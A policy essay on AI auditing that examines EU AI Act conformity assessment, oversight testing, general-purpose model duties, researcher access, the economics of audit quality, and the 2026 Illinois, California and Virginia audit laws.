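An auditor can easily confirm that the CV-screening tool has an override button and that its manual warns about automation bias, but neither shows that recruiters catch mistakes. A recruiter who reads only the ten highest-scoring CVs can't correct a wrongly low score on a CV they never open. A better test would insert invented CVs with deliberately wrong scores into the recruiters' normal work. The criterion might be that they notice at least 15 of 20, which would show with 95% confidence that they catch at least half of such errors.

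That test creates a scope problem because it measures the employer's recruiters, but the vendor must complete its assessment before selling the tool. The vendor can comply by making oversight possible, even if no customer ever overrides a score. The vendor could run the test on volunteers, but they would probably pay more attention than a recruiter with 300 CVs to read before a deadline.

The Act sets a more precise requirement for remote biometric identification systems. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. An auditor can count the verifications in the records. The rule may still fail, because two people who have both seen the system's match may both be inclined to agree with it.

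### The case for self-assessment

The vendor knows its tool better than any outsider and can assess a new release immediately. If a notified body had to assess every release, a known fault might harm applicants for months while they waited for the repair to be approved. There may also be too few qualified assessors for all the hiring, education and credit systems on the market. As long as the criteria are vague, an outside assessor might do little more than check paperwork, as the auditors of large platforms mostly did for the Digital Services Act's duties on risk.

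A provider that assesses its own system must still keep the technical documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities if they give reasons for requesting it. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

These penalties deter a careless vendor only if it is likely to be caught. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the tool scored her, so complaints will reveal few faults. New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law is a discouraging example. The vendor also chooses the accuracy measure and the test data, and decides when a change requires a new assessment.

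Self-assessment seems defensible for CV screening while there are no standards, provided that the authorities retest a random sample of the tools that vendors have declared compliant. The rechecks in Gujarat suggest that this could make the declarations more honest. Retesting would also give the Commission evidence that it would otherwise have little of. The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to other stand-alone systems, but in doing so it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

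### What the employer's own auditor gains

The Act doesn't give an employer's auditor any right to inspect the vendor, but some of its rules make an audit easier. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The employer's audit covers a full year, so a vendor that kept only the minimum could have deleted half the year's logs. The employer should therefore ask for longer retention in its contract.

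The model's developer may have no reason to cooperate, but it and the vendor must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide so that the vendor can comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that fail to do this. The vendor may also complain to the AI Office if the developer breaches its own duties. These rights belong to the vendor, so the employer's auditor benefits only if the vendor passes the information on.

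The amendments may also help with the gap in the audit's scope. The employer excluded ethnicity and disability because it held too little data on them, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a now lets employers use it where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, subject to safeguards. But it doesn't oblige applicants to supply the data, and one safeguard bars "other parties" from access. Read literally, that safeguard could stop an outside auditor from seeing the records behind a selection rate. A lawyer might argue that an auditor working on the employer's behalf isn't another party, but until a court or regulator settles the point, the auditor may have to write the calculation and watch the employer's staff run it.

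### Rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the language model that the vendor licenses. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, although open-source models are partly exempt. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if the total computation used to train it exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations.

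The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55, which sets out these duties, doesn't require the developer to hire an outside evaluator.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, goes further by committing the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, as well as testing the models themselves. These outside tests are evaluations, not audits. A company may skip them if its new model is about as safe as an existing one that it can treat as safe, which is largely the company's own judgement. It may also skip them if it has looked for a qualified evaluator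 and failed to find one, which is most likely when evaluators are scarce.

The Code's use of "assurance" could also mislead. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains that companies must assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. All four are internal to the company, so "risk assurance" here is closer to internal audit than to an independent practitioner's opinion.

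Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The European Parliament notes that the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked for standards on general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act shows how its powers over models build up:

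- It can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- If that isn't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's distribution or withdraw it from the market.

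These powers are broader than those of most auditors, because no contract limits them and the developer can't choose the examiner. But the AI Office doesn't have to examine every model, so a model with no published finding against it may never have been evaluated. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

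The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If the language model's developer sold its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool. It could inspect the developer's EU premises, order the developer to explain the system, and appoint external auditors. The vendor in the running example built its tool on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it.

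### Researchers and civil society

Some of the best-known findings about discrimination by AI came from people no company had hired, such as the ProPublica journalists who examined COMPAS. The AI Act gives the right to test a high-risk system or see its technical documentation to notified bodies and public authorities, not to people like them. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, but a university or a campaign group can't.

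The argument for including these outsiders is strongest for systems like the CV-screening tool, which no notified body examines. The vendor does its own assessment, the authority may never check it, and applicants lack the data and skills to find a pattern. A researcher with a test account could look for one by submitting pairs of CVs. The EU already accepted this principle in the Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms.

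Companies can reasonably object that giving anyone a right of access would expose trade secrets and applicants' personal data, and that badly designed tests could damage a sound product's reputation. These objections apply mainly to documents and real records. They are much weaker against giving vetted researchers the right to query a tool with invented CVs, because this would reveal little more than a paying customer can already see.

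Outsiders have some ways to take part. Anyone may complain to the authorities about an infringement. The EU database will contain each registered system's instructions for use, which include its declared accuracy, although entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. For general-purpose models, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a risk, and panel members may carry out evaluations. Uuk also reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum elected a co-chair from a civil-society group, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. The forum can advise the Commission, but membership doesn't give access to a vendor's tool.

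The people who write the harmonised standards will largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, so access to standard-setting matters too. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a request on 27 November for the Commission to make that process more transparent. If groups representing job applicants can see drafts in time to object, they may prevent a loophole like the one that let forensic laboratories comply with ASB 018 without adequate tests.

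## How gaps in the concepts affect demand for audits

Under the AI Act the CV vendor assesses its own tool, so an outsider will examine it only if somebody chooses to pay for an audit. The employer's board did, but that seems to be unusual. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees at a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026 named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Most of them worked on assurance, standards or policy, so the figure mainly reflects the concerns of suppliers and officials, and buyers might explain their reluctance differently.

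The UK government estimates in its 2025 roadmap that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed 12,500 people. It says this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down, which would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. But firms that check other companies' systems make up only a small part of this market. The roadmap also gives two counts of suppliers, 524 companies "operating in the market" and 161 UK-based assurance firms. The counts probably rest on different definitions, and demand for a service is hard to measure when people define it so differently.

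### Legal duties

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* traces demand to regulation, liability and market expectations. Regulation is the most direct source. When the Glasgow organisers asked which policy was most promising for raising demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41%, about four fewer people, chose transparency measures such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports.

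Unsettled regulation can delay demand for audits. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), summarising Partnership on AI's findings, reports that many organisations are putting off assurance until the rules become clearer. Wahl adds that regulation works only where there are agreed standards for assessing systems. He works for Armilla, which insures companies against AI failures and would benefit from a larger market for audits.

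### Liability and insurance

A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to find its faults early, but an audit also leaves a written record of them. The law firm Cooley warns developers in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. It advises them to consider what role legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, should play in an audit. Fear of liability may therefore increase demand for private advice while reducing demand for published audits, as it may have done among New York employers with low impact ratios.

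Insurers could make audits more attractive by charging audited companies less. Wahl describes a cycle in which audits help insurers price risk and cheaper cover helps pay for audits. Partnership on AI is more cautious, concluding that insurance can't readily be used to increase demand for audits because AI insurance needs many of the same foundations as AI assurance. According to Wahl, most policies are still "silent" on AI, meaning they don't mention it. Insurance also creates little demand for audits of harms that don't lead to lawsuits.

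Insurers would also have to insist on good audits. An employee of an AI insurance start-up asks on the Institute for Law & AI's blog whether outside verification will turn into box-ticking. That could easily happen if insurers gave the same discount for every report labelled an audit.

### Buyers, investors and reputation

Customers can require an audit before they sign a contract, and governments are large customers. Wahl reports that Partnership on AI wants public buyers to consider independent assurance in their decisions now and make it a condition of eligibility once the market matures. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* describes a weaker step, a UK government plan to make a self-assessment tool for companies part of public procurement. That would create demand for audits only if somebody had to check the companies' answers.

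According to Armilla's *Covering AI*, some large companies now require their AI suppliers to carry insurance against risks such as bias and system failure. This is an insurer's own account of demand for its product, and the requirement leads to an audit only if the insurer asks for one.

The most direct evidence that confusion puts buyers off comes from UK defence and security. Imperial College London found that buyers there want AI assurance because errors can have grave consequences and because they need to check suppliers' claims, but that "confusion over assurance offerings" constrains demand. It also lists four other constraints that would remain even without the confusion: barriers to sharing information, organisational culture, lack of funding and slow procurement.

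There is much less evidence about investors, although shareholders are the main readers of financial audits. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that venture capitalists hesitate to back firms that sell AI assurance because the market's ability to grow is unproven. This makes it harder for auditors to raise capital, but it doesn't show whether investors in AI developers want those developers audited. Fathom sponsored one of California's new audit laws, so it has an interest in how policymakers see this market.

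Reputation probably affects demand for audits, but Wahl thinks companies systematically underestimate the risk to their reputations. The UK government reports that the public cares as much about who provides the assurance as about how they do it. If so, a famous firm could charge a high price for a shallow audit.

### When buyers can't tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one

Confusion about quality can shrink a market, as George Akerlof explained in 1970 using second-hand cars. His explanation, now standard in economics, also applies to audits, because the buyer usually can't check the work.

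Take an invented market in which a rigorous audit costs the auditor 100 and is worth 150 to a buyer, while a superficial one costs 20 and is worth 30. Both end in a report with the same title. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value. If a share *q* of audits is rigorous, that average is:

150*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 120*q*

Buyers pay at most 30 + 120*q* for an audit, where *q* is the share of audits that are rigorous. If half are rigorous, buyers pay at most 90. A rigorous audit costs 100 to carry out, so a rigorous auditor loses at least 10 on each job and leaves the market. Rigorous auditors can cover their costs only if they supply at least 58% of all audits.

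| Share of audits that are rigorous | Most a buyer will pay | Rigorous auditor's profit | Superficial auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66 | −34 | 46 |
| 50% | 90 | −10 | 70 |
| 58% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 80% | 126 | 26 | 106 |

Rigorous audits can disappear even from a market that starts above 58%. At any price, a superficial auditor earns 80 more per job than a rigorous one, so some rigorous auditors will be tempted to switch to superficial audits, and new firms will enter to sell them. Once only superficial audits are left, buyers pay at most 30. Each rigorous audit would have created 50 of value (150 − 100), while each superficial one creates 10. A market with 100 buyers therefore creates 1,000 of value when it could have created 5,000, and to an outsider, demand for audits would look weak.

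This fits some of the evidence. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as quality improves. But the first barrier on Wahl's list is that companies don't know what could go wrong with their AI or that independent assurance exists. Such a company wouldn't buy a rigorous audit even if it came with a perfectly reliable label.

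The example also assumes that the buyer wants rigour. Suppose the CV vendor wants a report only for its advertising, and either kind of audit would bring in 60 of extra sales. The vendor will buy the superficial audit even if it understands the difference. A company that is legally required to have "an audit" and wants only to avoid the fine will do the same. Clearer concepts would help in these cases only if the vendor's customers, or the regulator, could recognise a superficial audit and refused to accept it.

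### What would keep rigorous auditors in the market

If every report stated its level of assurance and readers believed it, rigorous audits could sell for up to 150 and superficial ones for up to 30, and both could stay on the market. But a superficial auditor can also claim "reasonable assurance", so someone has to check that the work supports the stated level.

An accreditor could do that, and in the example it wouldn't have to be very strict. If there were 50 rigorous and 50 superficial auditors, it could admit all the rigorous ones and reject only 15 of the superficial ones. Rigorous auditors would then make up 59% of the market and just cover their costs. But if accreditation added 10 to the cost of every audit, the accreditor would have to reject 25 superficial auditors. It would also have to keep inspecting the auditors it had admitted, because a rigorous auditor could still earn 80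 more per audit by switching to superficial work.

Liability can offset that difference of 80. If one superficial audit in ten ends with the auditor paying damages, and rigorous auditors never have to pay, damages of more than 800 make rigour the cheaper choice. But a court would need some agreed idea of what a competent auditor does before it could hold anyone liable, and for much of AI there isn't one. Auditors who feared liability might also protect themselves by refusing to give a conclusion, as some did under the EU's Digital Services Act.

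Reputation can also give auditors some reason to be careful. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it had approved Enron's accounts. But Enron's bankruptcy was public. If an auditor fails to notice that a hiring system marks down nurses who trained abroad, the rejected nurses may never find out, leaving the auditor's reputation intact.

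### Do standards have to come first?

All these remedies need somebody to define good work, which suggests that legislators should wait for standards before they require audits. Many people who work on AI policy would instead require audits or disclosure now and base the standards on what auditors and companies learn.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends a version of this approach. The report is about SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which can inform later rules. The report accepts that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

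Financial auditing gives this view a good deal of support. The British Parliament required company audits in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. From 1933, US federal law required audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public. The American accounting profession issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure only in 1939, after the auditors of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had approved accounts that included large stocks of goods that didn't exist. They hadn't inspected the goods, because normal practice didn't require it. Auditors therefore worked for most of a century before their profession wrote down what a competent audit involved.

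The same history also gives reasons for caution about AI audits. By 1844 merchants had used double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, so even an untrained auditor could add up the ledger and count the cash. AI auditors have nothing comparable for most claims about how a system behaves. Many British companies also kept buying audits after 1856, when the law stopped requiring them, because shareholders and lenders wanted a check on managers. Private demand replaced a legal mandate in that period, but it seems weak for AI audits.

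The profession also learned from frauds, which cost investors money. A law about catastrophic risk can't sensibly rely on learning that way.

On balance, the history suggests that a mandate can come before the standards if auditors already have something to measure and somebody is responsible for turning early experience into rules. Auditors can measure selection rates in hiring, but an American state has now decided to require audits of developers' control over catastrophic risk, which auditors mostly can't measure.

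### The state laws of 2026

Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois required audits, California regulated auditors, and Virginia commissioned a study.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Criteria | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The act's section on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
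| California SB 813 | Nobody | None for AI systems; the state will write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | "Widely recognized industry standards", where appropriate ones exist | Registry due by 1 January 2029; only registered auditors may do covered audits from that date |
| Virginia's study | Nobody | None yet | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

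None of these laws requires the CV vendor or the employer to commission an audit. The developer of the language model may need one in Illinois, but that audit will cover catastrophic risk, not discrimination.

### Illinois: audits against the developer's own promises

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and transparency duties on large developers, but Illinois is the first state to also require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

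Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is broadly the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any "material deviations" and assesses the developer's internal controls.

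The weak point is that the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. For example, developer A might promise extra safeguards once its model succeeds in two out of ten simulated cyberattacks, while developer B sets its threshold at nine. Both models succeed in five. A adds the safeguards a week late, so its auditor reports a deviation, while B adds none and gets a clean report. Readers who compare only the auditors' conclusions will think B is the safer company.

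The act doesn't define the central audit concepts. It doesn't specify how large a deviation must be to count as material, or how much non-compliance substantial compliance allows. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the act doesn't identify them. An accounting firm would probably use its profession's assurance rules, and a specialist AI laboratory might use its own methods. The act also doesn't set a level of assurance. It requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

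Cooley expects these audits to examine whether safeguards work. An auditor could do that as part of assessing internal controls, but the act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model.

Under the act's independence rules, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one indefinitely. The act also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

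The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor with few notes will find it hard to defend their conclusion a year later, and nobody else will be able to check it. As the act is worded, even the state agency and the attorney general appear to be entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

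A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think an audit at their second assurance level would cost about the same amount. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to buy more than the cheapest audit that satisfies the act. The act also has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. Developers may still want a rigorous audit because their customers, insurers or staff will read the result.

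### California: rules for auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The article refers to the state's "new audit requirements", but the requirements apply to auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) rules out any duty to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit.

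Earlier versions of SB 813 would have increased demand for audits more than the final law does. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft under which, if someone sued over an injury or damage, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Developers would have strongly wanted such a certificate, but they would have had just as much reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That is probably the right choice while nobody can say how reliable the audits are, but it makes the certificate much less valuable to developers.

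The legislature also dropped the provision that would have addressed the missing criteria. According to a California Assembly analysis of a mid-2026 draft, a new commission would have published standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum set for legal compliance and a stricter set for safety. The final law instead requires a state agency to consider existing standards, consult working groups and write criteria for the organisations that carry out the assessments.

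AB 1405, in the text given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets rules for auditors' conduct. Registered auditors may not judge their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit, including evidence they couldn't get, and keep the documents behind their results for ten years. An auditor who works under note-taking restrictions like those Illinois permits may struggle to meet the record-keeping rule. Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, which lends some support to Brown's view that accountants have already worked out the structure of an audit.

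The registry will show buyers who is selling audits and which standards each auditor claims to use. But rigorous and superficial auditors can both register, and the state has to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. In the invented market, the registry would raise the share of rigorous audits only if the agency investigated complaints and removed bad auditors. The law permits this but doesn't require the agency to inspect auditors' work.

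AB 1405 is also unclear about which audits it covers. Its definition refers to controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". California law forbids discrimination in hiring, so a voluntary audit of a CV-screening tool's bias controls might qualify. If it does, employers in California will have to use a registered auditor for such audits from 2029.

### Virginia: a study before a licence

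Virginia's bill, as introduced, would have let verification organisations apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature turned this into a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how well current methods work and what a scheme would cost. The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework.

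The order makes sense, since a state can't license people to apply measures that don't exist. But the study covers only standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. A licence based on those standards might not cover audits of hiring tools, because losing the chance of an interview is neither a personal injury nor property damage.

The report was due by 1 November 2026. It is unclear whether the commission met that deadline, and a web search found no copy. In late October, Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

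### How to read the results

Illinois will provide the clearest test of whether mandates can come before standards. Its first audits should begin in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. If, after two or three rounds, audit firms mean roughly the same thing by "material deviation" and developers have replaced vague promises with ones an auditor can check, that would be good evidence for starting with a mandate. If most reports only confirm that the right documents exist, as many early platform audits in Europe did, the case for writing criteria first will look stronger.

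The comparison with California won't be clean, because many of the same developers do business in both states and Californian officials can adopt whatever works in Illinois. Few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so there will also be few audits.

### Does postponing the AI Act remove demand or delay it?

There is little direct evidence yet of how postponing the AI Act's main high-risk duties to December 2027 has affected demand for audits, and the effect probably differs between kinds of system.

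The postponement mostly delays demand for audits of AI in products such as medical devices, for which safety law often requires an outside assessor. The manufacturer of a new device will still need the assessment when the rules apply.

The 16-month delay will permanently remove some demand for audits, because more systems will reach the market before the rules apply, and many of those will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The delay also gives the standards bodies time to finish their standards for biometric systems, which would free many providers of those systems from outside assessment.

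Outside audits were not compulsory for CV screening, but the delay may have removed voluntary demand from vendors that wanted independent help before the deadline. Some of these vendors will come back in 2027, and others may expect another postponement and keep waiting.

A delay can also drive out suppliers. If a small audit firm hired a team for August 2026 at €50,000 a month and its clients waited until December 2027, the firm would need €800,000 to keep the team. A large accounting firm can move its staff to other work, but a specialist may have to close. If demand then returned, fewer people might be able to test AI systems, and buyers still wouldn't have an agreed way to tell which of them do it well.
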